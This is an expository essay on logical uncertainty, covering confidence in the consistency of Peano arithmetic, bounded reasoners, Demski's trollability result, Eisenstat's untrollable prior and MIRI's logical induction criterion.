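The most common reason for believing Con(PA) is that PA has an intended model. Its axioms are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, its rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is not true. No derivation can therefore end in 0 = 1. To turn this into a formal proof by induction on the length of derivations, one needs a notion of truth that covers every arithmetical sentence. PA cannot define one, so the proof has to use set theory or add truth as a new notion. Informally, the argument gives another lower bound:

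P(Con(PA)) ≥ P(all the axioms of PA are true).

A coherent reasoner can be certain of each axiom without settling the right-hand side, because the claim that all of them are true cannot be expressed as a sentence of PA. For each finite list of its axioms, PA proves that the list is consistent. Any derivation of 0 = 1 would use only finitely many axioms, so together these theorems cover every possible derivation. The reasoner can still have a credence of 0.7 in Con(PA), which makes this another unfinished case analysis.

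Gerhard Gentzen gave a different proof in 1936. It uses ordinals, which continue the counting sequence beyond all the natural numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on, through ω², ω^ω and ever taller towers of ω. The first ordinal after all these towers is ε₀. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every PA derivation, and showed how to turn any derivation of 0 = 1 into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this step would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so PA has no derivation of 0 = 1.

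Apart from the descent principle, Gentzen's proof uses only elementary reasoning about finite objects, which is much weaker than PA. Someone who doubts induction in PA for complicated properties could therefore still find the proof convincing. But PA proves the descent principle only for each tower separately, not for all towers at once, or it would prove Con(PA). Gentzen's proof thus requires the reader to accept a general claim that PA proves only case by case.

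A third reason is that nobody has derived a contradiction from PA in roughly a century of work with it. People have found contradictions in basic principles sooner than that. Bertrand Russell found one in Gottlob Frege's system in 1902, nine years after Frege published the first volume. But this record is weaker evidence about very long derivations. Brauer mentions Rohit Parikh's idea of an almost consistent theory, whose only contradictions take unfeasibly long to derive. Suppose a reasoner starts with credences of 0.9 that PA is consistent, 0.05 that it has a contradiction people would have found by now, and 0.05 that it has only unfeasibly long ones. The record rules out the second possibility and raises the credence in Con(PA) to 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95. More decades without a contradiction would not raise it further.

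Cheng gives further reasons for preferring PA + Con(PA) to PA + not-Con(PA). The second theory proves its own inconsistency, and it is no stronger than PA in the sense that one can translate it into PA so that all its theorems become theorems of PA. Cheng considers the combined case decisive, but strength is not evidence of truth, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. Cheng's most direct argument is that the second theory proves a false sentence, "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1". Cheng acknowledges that calling this sentence false presupposes the standard natural numbers.

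### Does accepting PA commit one to its consistency?

Many logicians find it odd to accept a theory while doubting that it is consistent. The implicit commitment thesis, a name that Brauer takes from Walter Dean, is that anyone who accepts a mathematical theory is also committed to certain statements that the theory does not prove. The usual candidates are reflection principles, which express trust in the theory's proofs. The local reflection principle for a sentence χ is

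if PA proves χ, then χ.

When χ is 0 = 1, which PA refutes, this amounts to Con(PA). The stronger uniform principle covers all instances of a formula at once: if PA proves φ(n) for every n, then φ(n) holds for every n.

After adding such a principle to PA, one can add the corresponding principle for the enlarged theory, and so on through the ordinals. As Cheng recounts, Alan Turing showed that for any true universal claim U, some sequence of consistency statements proves U, and Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that uniform reflection does the same for every arithmetical truth. These results are of limited use because they depend on how one describes the ordinals. In Turing's proof, the description of the sequence contains U, and it describes a genuine ordinal only if U is true. So one would already have to know that U is true to trust the sequence that proves it.

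Brauer uses mathematical certainty to argue for the local principles. Whatever follows from what is certain is also certain, and it is certain that χ holds if the axioms of PA hold and χ can be proved from them. Anyone who is certain of the axioms is therefore in a position to be certain that χ holds if PA proves it. The argument covers only reasoners who grasp the axioms under a description that they recognise and accept, because PA has infinitely many axioms and nobody can survey them all.

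This argument takes the ordinary meaning of "finite" for granted. In the nonstandard models of PA + not-Con(PA), the axioms of PA hold and 0 = 1 is false, yet 0 = 1 has a "proof". To dismiss this case, one has to reply that the "proof" is not finite. People who understand "finite" in the ordinary way can make that reply, but a reasoner that knows only what follows from the axioms of PA cannot. The argument therefore does not show that coherence requires certainty about Con(PA).

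*A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) goes further and derives the uniform principle. It assumes that commitments stay the same when a list of axioms is replaced with a trivially equivalent one, and that they include any generalisation if the theory proves that all its instances are axioms. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) sketches the proof, which starts by rewriting the list of axioms. For Con(PA), one can add "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and so on, since PA already proves each of these. PA also proves that the new list contains every instance, so Con(PA) is among the commitments. The second assumption resembles premise 4 of the unfinished case analysis, but it applies only when the theory proves that it has all the instances, so it doesn't help with Goldbach's conjecture.

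Dean objects that some reasonable positions support one theory and nothing beyond it. *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* (Colclough, 2024) explains that Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory cannot prove. Daniel Isaacson, for example, holds that PA captures exactly the truths we can perceive directly from our grasp of the natural numbers. To see that Con(PA) is true, we also need the concept of a proof. Brauer grants that a creature could understand numbers without that concept, and restricts the thesis to those who have it.

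Dean's other example is William Tait's account of finitism, which holds that the acceptable theorems are those of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Brauer replies that a finitist in Tait's sense can accept each axiom of this theory but cannot survey the theory as a whole, because describing it requires a general notion of function that the finitist lacks. The finitist therefore never accepts the theory under a description, so the thesis does not apply.

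Colclough looks for a compromise by weakening both sides. Accepting PA may commit someone to principles about truth, stated in a larger vocabulary, that prove no new arithmetical sentences and so leave Con(PA) open. But Colclough points out that someone who follows Isaacson may believe Con(PA) on other grounds, so this dispute is about the source of the belief and need not affect the credence. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, similarly holds that reflecting on a theory one accepts can warrant belief in its consistency without justifying that belief.

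### Do independent sentences have truth values?

A more radical response is that a sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute has no truth value, so there is nothing to be confident about. *Is mathematics like a game?* (2023) sets out a formalist view of this kind. On this view, calling Gödel's sentence G true means only that a stronger system, such as set theory, proves that G holds in a structure called the natural numbers. Anyone who cites G as an absolute truth beyond proof is assuming that arithmetical sentences have definite truth values. This is a fair point about what Gödel's theorems establish, but it does not show that the assumption is false.

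The view is most plausible for the continuum hypothesis, the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. No computation could find a counterexample to it. *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013) says that Feferman accepts the natural numbers but regards the continuum hypothesis as inherently vague, and that Joel David Hamkins is a pluralist even about arithmetical truth.

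It is difficult to maintain that a universal claim U lacks a truth value because it is independent of PA. Independence means that no number codes a PA proof of U or of its negation. This is itself a universal claim, and PA does not prove it, because it implies Con(PA). A sceptic who calls U independent must therefore treat a different unprovable universal claim as true, and U follows from that claim. *On Arithmetical Pluralism* (Picollo and Waxman, 2021) describes a related objection by Hilary Putnam and Peter Koellner, that because arithmetic can encode proofs, one cannot be a pluralist about arithmetical truth while treating consistency as a matter of fact.

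Cheng reports that Picollo and Waxman defend a pluralism on which conflicting theories can each be true in their own language. On this view, someone who accepts PA + not-Con(PA) would mean something different by "number" or "proof". But this doesn't settle the original question, since one can still ask whether a computer searching for a derivation of 0 = 1 from PA will ever stop.

It is harder to explain what gives universal claims their truth values. Warren and Waxman argue that it does not help to explain why arithmetical truth is determinate if we imagine a machine that checks φ(0) in half a second, φ(1) in a quarter of a second and so on, finishing the endless check in one second. One difficulty is that describing the machine as taking one step for every natural number already uses the notion that needs explaining. Hartry Field instead tried to connect arithmetical words to physical ones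 under certain hypotheses about the cosmos, an approach that Picollo and Waxman (2023) mention in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*. For example, if time never ends and every future moment is finitely many seconds away, the sequence of seconds could fix what "finite" means. Arithmetic would then depend on a claim about physics that might be false.

A sceptic can more easily deny truth values to Π2 sentences such as the twin prime conjecture, which no single computation could refute. One could hold that an arithmetical sentence has a truth value only if some computation would verify it if true or refute it if false. But if "every number" is definite enough for Goldbach's conjecture, the sceptic has to explain why it becomes indefinite when followed by "there is a larger prime p". Independence from PA alone is also a poor reason to deny a sentence a truth value, since set theory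 proves the Paris–Harrington principle, which is independent of PA.

Cheng proposes that the justification for accepting an independent sentence depends on what is needed to prove it. A proof in standard set theory is decisive. Other sentences require large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and the case for those axioms weakens as the sets get larger. In 2025, Harvey Friedman announced an explicit universal claim about finite objects that implies the consistency of set theory with some of these axioms added. Someone who doubts that consistency may reasonably be unsure whether Friedman's claim is true. Cheng classes such doubt as agnosticism, not pluralism, and a single counterexample would still disprove the claim.

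## Reasoners who have not yet drawn the consequences of what they know

Under Premise 1 of the unfinished case analysis, a reasoner has credence 1 in every instance of U that PA proves. Nobody meets this standard. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person must compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

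Without premise 1, the case analysis no longer requires certainty about U. It is harder to say which credences a reasoner may have in instances it has not computed, and how those credences should change once it computes them. Christiano's puzzle depends on the second question.

### Possibilities that a person has not ruled out

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person's credences need to respect only the implications that the person has worked out. In the usual Dutch book argument, credences are irrational if they lead someone to accept bets that lose money in every logically possible world. Hacking replaced logically possible worlds with personally possible ones, which the person's experience and reasoning have not yet ruled out. For someone who has not done the calculation, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 3 in some personally possible worlds. This person can acceptably give each of the ten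 possible values a credence of 1/10, because the bets that lose money in every logically possible world do not lose in every personally possible one.

Pettigrew shows that the same change works for arguments based on accuracy, and calls the resulting norm Personal Probabilism. A person's credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in their personally possible worlds. The norm is weak at first. Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, but has not noticed that C is "A or B". They have ruled out none of the eight ways to assign truth values to the three sentences, so the norm allows even a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in C. Once they notice how C is built, they rule out four of the eight, and their credence in C must be at least as high as their credences in A and in B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they then learn that A and B cannot both be true,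 only three possibilities remain and their credence in C must equal the sum.

Pettigrew can still fault people who never bother to think. He adapts Good's theorem on free information to account for the time, effort or money that reasoning takes. On this view, a person ought to do a piece of reasoning if the expected improvement in their later decisions outweighs what the reasoning takes. Suppose someone will win $100 for correctly naming a remote digit of π. A guess is worth $10 on average and a computed answer $100, so they should compute the digit if doing so costs less than $90, and otherwise guess. The standard also varies from person to person. A logic teacher who has derived one of De Morgan's laws a hundred times is irrational to doubt it, but a first-year student who would need an hour to check it may not be. A being that could reason without spending any time, effort or money would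 have to be logically omniscient to be rational.

We still have some reason to share Savage's suspicion, because estimating the value of a computation also takes time and reasoning, and we can ask whether that estimate is worth making. People usually settle such questions by habit or rough judgement, and Pettigrew's rule does not determine when to stop.

Pettigrew's account has a mixed effect on Christiano's puzzle. A reasoner that already had credences in φ(0), φ(1) and so on should condition on a proof of φ(0) just as it would on a report from the machine. Ten proofs then raise its credence in U from 0.1 to 0.99, and the limited reasoner has no advantage over a powerful one that started with the same credences.

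But Pettigrew also allows for learning that rules out worlds without confirming any sentence in which the person had a credence. The new credences must then result from spreading the old ones over the personally possible worlds, discarding the worlds ruled out, and scaling up the rest. Suppose the powerful reasoner had a credence of 0.1 in U and none in φ(0) before it proved φ(0). It can divide its credence of 0.9 in not-U however it likes between worlds where φ(0) holds and worlds where φ(0) fails. The proof leaves its credence in U at 0.1 if all of the 0.9 is on worlds where φ(0) holds, and raises it to 1 if all of the 0.9 is on worlds where φ(0) fails. A reasoner that computes the easy cases before it has any opinion about them may therefore stay at 0.1 without breaking this rule, and the limited reasoner keeps its advantage.

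### Knowledge that is out of reach

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, start from a case in which standard decision theory leads to the wrong choice. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson can reach a note on which Moriarty has written the answer. Looking at it is obviously rationally permissible. But the standard theory assumes that Watson is coherent and therefore already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

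If we simply drop coherence, Watson may look, but he may also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. One might instead require people to respect obvious entailments only, so that their credence in A is no higher than their credence in B whenever A obviously entails B. Elga and Rayo show that this is impossible to keep separate from full coherence. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to A_n, then

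P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(A_n),

so the credences also respect the entailment from A₁ to A_n. A long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps, and its conclusion may be far from obvious.

The same argument raises a problem for Pettigrew's Personal Probabilism. Suppose a person rules out "A and not B" on Monday and "B and not C" on Tuesday. No world with A true and C false remains, so Personal Probabilism requires their credence in A to be no higher than their credence in C, even if they have never thought about the two together. Pettigrew replies to a similar worry that nobody can rule out worlds without realising it. That is plausible for the worlds each step rules out, but less plausible for what the steps exclude only in combination.

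Elga and Rayo's solution is to give one person several credence functions, each tied to a condition. They compare two people trying to fill in the blanks in a six-letter word that ends in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt" and would agree at once that it ends in those letters, but only one of them thinks of it. The other has the information when someone mentions the word, but not when looking at the blanks. On their account, a person should act on the credences that belong to their present condition. As their attention moves, new obvious information becomes available, and they can choose what to attend to next by maximising expected utility as usual. Each step of a long proof can then be obvious when the person reaches it, even though they never have the whole proof in mind at once.

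Fragmentation gives the powerful reasoner a way to learn from cases it already knows. It might have proved φ(0) to φ(9) in ten separate pieces of work, and have a credence of 0.1 in U when none of those proofs comes to mind. Recalling them would raise its credence to 0.99, just as the machine's reports do for the limited reasoner. Once both reasoners have all ten cases in view, neither has an advantage. Fragmentation does not explain why a reasoner with all ten in view would still give U a credence of 0.1.

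It is also unclear what someone could be ignorant of within a single fragment. Elga and Rayo's credence functions are each coherent over possible worlds, and 4 = 2 + 2 in every possible world, so each function gives it full credence. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose work they build on, held that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about language, for example about whether a sentence expresses a truth. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this idea, combined with fragmentation, does not explain how ordinary people fall so far short of logical omniscience. If they are right, fragmentation needs a different account of what someone lacks before they compute φ(1000).

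### Christiano's algorithm

In a 2014 report, Christiano tried to turn non-omniscience into a practical algorithm. *Logical Induction* groups this work with Hacking's proposal and Demski's 2012 prior, because all three require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. A note by Hahn (2013), *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes how Christiano, Hahn and others approached the problem at a MIRI workshop the previous December. Their reasoner has a finite memory containing a set S of sentences, and its credences obey the usual rules of coherence only within S. The credence in φ must equal the sum of the credences in "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" only if all three sentences are in S, and two equivalent sentences must have the same credence only if one can write out a proof of their equivalence using only sentences in S.

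The reasoner does not have to respect proofs that use sentences outside S. If it accepts the axioms of PA, it is certain of their simple consequences but may doubt an instance whose proof needs a sentence it does not have in memory. It updates by conditioning. According to the abstract that MIRI published, a mathematical theory can act as a hidden structure behind physical observations, which makes those observations evidence about abstract mathematics. A report from the machine in Christiano's puzzle is one such observation.

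These rules barely constrain the starting credences, and much of the workshop was about how a reasoner should generalise from cases. A reasoner that learns that 90 per cent of a long list of unrelated statements are true should have a credence of about 0.9 in any particular one. Christiano noticed that Demski's prior fails this test. Take 10¹⁰⁰ statements φ(1), φ(2) and so on, where φ is a new symbol that no axiom constrains, and condition on exactly 90 per cent of them being true. Demski's process settles statements by fair coin tosses until it has made 10⁹⁹ of them false, which takes about 2 × 10⁹⁹ tosses, and then has to make the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ true. Because it tends to draw short sentences first, a statement about a number with a short description still gets a credence of about 0.5. The easy cases in Christiano's puzzle are the ones with short descriptions, so this prior applies the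 general trend least to the cases a reasoner would check first.

Christiano suggested choosing the credences that maximise something like entropy, a quantity that is largest when credences are as even as the rules allow. Hahn gives a naive version that adds up a term for each sentence in S, with more weight on shorter sentences. A very small example shows how a method like this can produce the paradox of ignorance. Let S contain only U, φ(0), their negations, and a trivial truth and falsehood. The entropy is highest when U and φ(0) each have credence 1/2. What happens next depends on how the reasoner finds out about φ(0):

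| How the reasoner learns φ(0) | What it does | New credence in U |
|---|---|---|
| The machine reports it | conditions: P(U) / P(φ(0)) = 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 |
| The reasoner proves it | fixes P(φ(0)) at 1 and maximises entropy again | 1/2 |

Proving φ(1), φ(2) and later instances in the same way would leave U at 1/2 each time. The jump to 1 after a single report is absurdly large, and Hahn doesn't call any of the workshop's ideas a complete proposal. But the gap between the two rows is a small example of Christiano's puzzle. With a method of this kind, the limited reasoner has an advantage only while it gets the easy cases from the machine. If it computes them itself and then recalculates its credences, it ends up with the credences the powerful reasoner already has.

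### A constant has only one coherent price

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing. They consider a betting game of de Finetti's in which one player names a price for a quantity, and an opponent can buy or sell as much of it as they like at that price. If the quantity is a digit of π that is in fact 7, any price other than 7 guarantees the opponent a profit. So the only coherent price for a mathematical constant is its value. This is the basic objection to treating mathematical uncertainty as ordinary probability, because conditioning requires credences spread over several possible answers, which coherence rules out here.

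One existing way around the objection is to let a reasoner have credences in some sentences without having credences in everything it could build from them with "and", "or" and "not", as Hahn's note does with its finite set S. Another uses Good's idea of the statistician's stooge, an assistant who withholds some of the evidence. For π, the stooge would report that an envelope contains a digit without revealing where the digit came from. A credence of 1/10 in each possible digit is then coherent, but only because the reasoner ignores something it knows, which violates the principle of using all one's evidence.

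Seidenfeld and colleagues instead propose as a guide rates of incoherence, which compare the loss that a person's prices guarantee with the size of the bets. Someone who gives each possible digit a credence of 0.1 is certain to lose $0.10 if they buy a $1 ticket on a wrong digit, and $0.90 if they sell one on the right digit. Computing the digit removes both losses, so in a sense thinking improves the person's credences, even without coherent conditioning.

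In Christiano's example, the limited reasoner starts with a credence of 0.55 in φ(0), so it will accept $0.55 for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. The powerful reasoner would not. Once the limited reasoner has computed the ten easy cases, neither reasoner can suffer a sure loss on them. If a sure loss has to follow from PA, their credences in U (0.99 for the limited reasoner and 0.1 for the powerful one) do not affect the measure, because PA does not settle U. If every mathematical truth counts, as in de Finetti's game, the only coherent price for U is 1 and the limited reasoner scores better. But nobody could calculate that score without already knowing that U is true.

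### True theorems in a misleading order

Christiano suggested that a proof should have the same effect as a report from the machine. This would close the gap in the entropy example, but it requires the reasoner to condition on theorems as it proves them. Demski showed in *All mathematicians are trollable* that whoever chooses the order of the theorems can manipulate such a reasoner's beliefs without lying.

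In standard set theory, the axiom of choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Someone who finds this incredible may become less confident in the axiom after learning of the implication. Trivial proofs distorted the credences of Demski's logically ignorant reasoner in the same way. A proof that x implies y rules out "x and not y", which removes credence only from x. For example, if "x and y" has credence 0.5 and "x and not y" has 0.3, ruling out the latter leaves possibilities with a total credence of 0.7, so the credence in x falls from 0.8 to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

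To push a credence as low as one likes, the reductions must not become too small. A proof due mainly to Scott Garrabrant guarantees this for any credences that a program computes, that respect "and", "or" and "not", and that give no theorem of PA a credence of 0:

1. Choose any sentence x with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Some theorem t of PA has P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a conditional credence above 1/2, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing these credences, but no program that always halts can do that.
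3. PA proves t, so it also proves "x implies t".
4. Show the reasoner the proof of "x implies t". Conditioning removes "x and not t", which is at least half of the reasoner's credence in x, and leaves not-x alone. The odds on x fall by at least half.
5. The new credences still meet the conditions, so repeat the process with another theorem.

Ten rounds lower the credence in x from 0.9 to below 0.01. Applying the same steps to not-x raises the credence in x, and a manipulator can alternate between lowering and raising it for as long as PA neither proves nor refutes x. Every theorem in the sequence is true, and each may be as unrelated to x as the Banach–Tarski theorem is to Goldbach's conjecture.

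Demski's own proposal was to condition on "PA proves t" instead of t, so that the reasoner would take in new theorems in a way that its earlier self would endorse. This helps a little, because the manipulation then works only on sentences that meet further conditions. But for some sentences that PA never settles, inserting extra theorems can still make the credence swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Demski worried mainly that reasoners would mislead themselves, since they must choose which proofs to look for and might happen on a bad order. One suggested remedy was to consider how someone selected the theorems, just as a person who sees only red balls from a mixed pit should ask who is picking them out. Demski had not found a good way to model this.

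For the paradox itself, conditioning on proofs gives the result Christiano wanted. Ten proved instances raise the credence in U from 0.1 to 0.99 whether the reasoner heard them from the machine or computed them, so the limited reasoner loses its advantage. But ten well-chosen theorems of the form "U implies t" would each halve the odds and together bring the credence back to 0.1 or lower. A powerful reasoner finds more theorems than a limited one, so it has more chances to come across such a sequence.

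### The untrollable prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician*, which Demski posted in January 2018, presents a solution by Sam Eisenstat. It modifies Demski's earlier prior, in which a random process builds a theory one sentence at a time. In Eisenstat's version, the process rejects a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The process draws sentences from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence positive probability.

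Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence of sentences the process keeps as the order in which the reasoner learns them. When the reasoner sees its first theorem, it conditions on "the first sentence in the sequence is this one", then does the same for the second theorem, and so on. The process draws each new sentence from μ regardless of what it will draw later, so the fact that a particular theorem came next is not itself evidence about x, and the theorem affects the reasoner's beliefs about x only through the sentences it now excludes.

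As long as the announced theorems have not settled x, the process could draw x next, with a probability of at least μ(x). It could also draw not-x next, with a probability of at least μ(not x). So the credence in x always satisfies

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x),

whatever order the theorems come in. Nobody can push it all the way to 0 or 1. A program can calculate these credences to any desired accuracy, and they converge as theorems come in, even for sentences that PA never settles. The limit depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent.

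The bounds are weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation, pointed out that the weights in μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level, and at most a hundred can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For all but finitely many sentences, the bounds would allow the probability to swing from below 0.01 to above 0.99. Another commenter called the method of avoiding manipulation "a bit cheaty". The reasoner always expects the next theorem to come from μ, and will never suspect that someone is choosing theorems to mislead it, however long the pattern continues.

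Under this prior, the reasoner also learns very little from instances. The prior does not build in the meaning of "for every", so U and φ(0) are connected only after the reasoner has seen the theorem "U implies φ(0)". Suppose the reasoner has seen it, and the process draws only from U, φ(0) and their negations, with equal weights. If the process draws U first, U is true. If it draws not-U or not-φ(0), U is false. If it draws φ(0), U and not-U are equally likely to follow. The credence in U is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.375, and it rises to 0.5 once the reasoner sees a proof of φ(0). With ten instances linked to U in this way, the credence starts at about 0.09 and again rises to 0.5 after all ten have been proved, compared with 0.99 in the original example. Proving an instance removes one way for U to be false, but does not make U more likely than not.

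The limited reasoner has no advantage here once it has computed the easy cases. What the process can draw next depends only on the theorems already announced. Two reasoners who use the same μ and have seen the same theorems therefore have the same credence in U, regardless of which of them learned the cases first or whether the machine supplied them. If PA does not prove U, both credences stay below 1 − μ(not U) forever.

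Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to add the missing ability to generalise. Appel's version also draws small programs that act as constraints, each of which accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit. One of them might reject every list that contains the negation of some φ(n). The reasoner drops any constraint that rejects the theorems it has seen, so constraints that fit the theorems gain influence over what it expects next. The constraints could also replace the strict requirement of consistency under "and", "or" and "not", which can take exponential time to check and leaves no room for doubt about large logic puzzles. However, Appel found that a constraint can end up rejecting both a sentence and its negation, and the reasoner then expects that constraint to lapse.

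Even without the flaw, learning to expect φ(n) for each new n would not determine the credence in U. Among the constraints that fit every instance, some also rule out U and others rule out its negation. If PA neither proves nor refutes U, no theorem will eliminate either group, so the credence in U will continue to depend on the groups' initial weights.

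## How a logical inductor treats the unfinished check

Under Appel's scheme, a reasoner can learn to expect φ(n) for each new n while its credence in U still depends on its starting weights. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI published in 2016, leaves a similar gap between the instances and the general claim, but it comes with proofs of what the reasoner will learn and why the gap stays open. It is the most developed formal treatment of uncertainty about mathematics, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one way for an agent to treat statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

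On any particular day, a logical inductor avoids the problem of the unfinished case analysis by violating premise 1, because it assigns probability below 1 to many instances that PA proves. In the limit, it satisfies premise 1 and violates premise 4.

### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* describes the reasoner as a market. A program called the deductive process publishes theorems day by day. On day n, it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner names a price between $0 and $1 for each share and must buy or sell at that price. The reasoner's credence in a sentence χ on day n, written P_n(χ), is the price of χ's share that day.

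The customers are programs called traders, which use all the prices so far to compute what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot make it switch abruptly from buying to selling.

Because many shares will never pay out, a trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. Each assignment gives a total value for the trader's cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all the assignments still possible on each day, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets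 it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and the deductive process publishes this theorem on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has risked at most $5 by then. After 100 days it has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and it gains another $0.50 every day, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also exploit a market through shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30 cost $5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", every remaining assignment makes at least one of them true, so the holdings are worth at least $10. A trader that could keep buying at those prices would exploit the market without ever learning which is true.

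### Why a program can meet the criterion

The reasoner has to set prices that traders cannot exploit, even when their trades depend on those prices. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below $0.50. If traders could buy it at any price below $0.50 and sell it at any other price, they would profit whatever price the reasoner set. But if a trader's orders vary continuously with the price, there must be a price between buying and selling at which it does neither, and the reasoner can choose that price.

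*Logical Induction* uses this fact to construct a computable inductor:

1. List all the efficient traders. For trader number k and each whole number b, make a copy that limits its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars. Trader k joins the market on day k.
2. Combine the copies into one large trader, scaling each copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The possible losses add up to at most $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited profit and would exploit the market too.
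3. On day n, find prices at which the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars under every assignment of truth values.
4. The large trader's gains over all days then add up to less than $1. It does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

Step 3 relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Given any set of prices, an adjustment rule raises the price of each share the large trader would buy and lowers the price of each share it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous, so by the theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the large trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. A program can find rational prices close enough to these by trying one set after another.

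### Confidence in an instance before its proof

The theorem most relevant to the instances of U is provability induction. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of sentences χ_1, χ_2 and so on, and PA proves all of them, then P_n(χ_n) approaches 1 as n grows. This holds however long the proofs are.

Let χ_n be the sentence "10^(10ⁿ) is the sum of two primes". χ_20 is short, but the number in it has about 10²⁰ digits. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves every χ_n by a finite computation, so the inductor's credence in χ_n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, long before the deductive process reaches the proof. For large enough n, the credence in χ_n also stays close to 1 on all later days.

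If the price of χ_n on day n fell below $0.90 for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one such share, wait for the deductive process to publish the proof, and gain at least $0.10. It could repeat this forever with later sentences, never having more than $0.90 at risk. That would be exploitation, so the price can fall below $0.90 only finitely often. The same argument works for any price below $1.

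The theorem applies even when PA cannot prove that the pattern holds in general. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once, but it can prove it for each input by running the program. The inductor therefore becomes confident about each new input before anyone could finish running the program on it.

When no efficient method predicts the answers, the inductor learns their frequencies. If no efficient trader can predict certain remote digits of π, the inductor's credence that the next of them is 7 approaches 1/10, and the sum of its credences in the ten possible values approaches 1. Someone who has computed the digit can still win money from the inductor. The criterion requires only that no efficient trader can keep finding such opportunities and make unlimited profits. This relaxes the demand that a mathematical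 constant have only one coherent price.

### What the prices settle on

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of χ kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high price. Prices converge for any deductive process that a program can run, so no program can order the theorems in a way that makes the credence in χ swing forever, which is what happened to Demski's reasoner that conditioned on proofs. However, the convergence theorem does not guarantee that two orders lead to the same limit.

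Let P_∞ be the credences on which the prices settle. The limit coherence theorem shows that P_∞ obeys the probability axioms and gives 1 to everything PA proves. If the price of a theorem stayed below $0.95, a trader could buy a share at a profit every day after the theorem's publication. If A and B could not both be true but the price of "A or B" stayed $0.05 below the combined price of A and B, a trader could repeatedly buy a share of "A or B" and sell a share each of A and B. The payouts would cancel, leaving $0.05 profit each time. Like the credences that Mercier and colleagues construct, P_∞ is coherent, and a program can approach it but can never show how close it has come.

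If U is true, P_∞ assigns probability 1 to every instance and 0 to every F_n. Its credence in U depends on whether PA proves U. By the non-dogmatism theorem, for any sentence χ, P_∞(χ) is below 1 if PA does not prove χ, and above 0 if PA does not refute χ.

The proof uses a trader that bets against U, a true universal claim that PA does not prove. Suppose the price of not-U fell towards 0. The trader could buy one share of not-U once it cost at most $0.50, another once it cost at most $0.25, another at $0.125 and so on. It could never lose more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit. Since PA does not prove U, there is always some assignment that fits all the published theorems and makes not-U true. Each share is worth $1 in that assignment, so the possible value of the trader's holdings would also grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices cannot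 be exploited in this way, so the price of not-U settles above 0.

This trader never receives any money, because U is true. Its gain exists only in assignments that correspond to nonstandard models of PA. The criterion counts these assignments because no theorem of PA rules them out.

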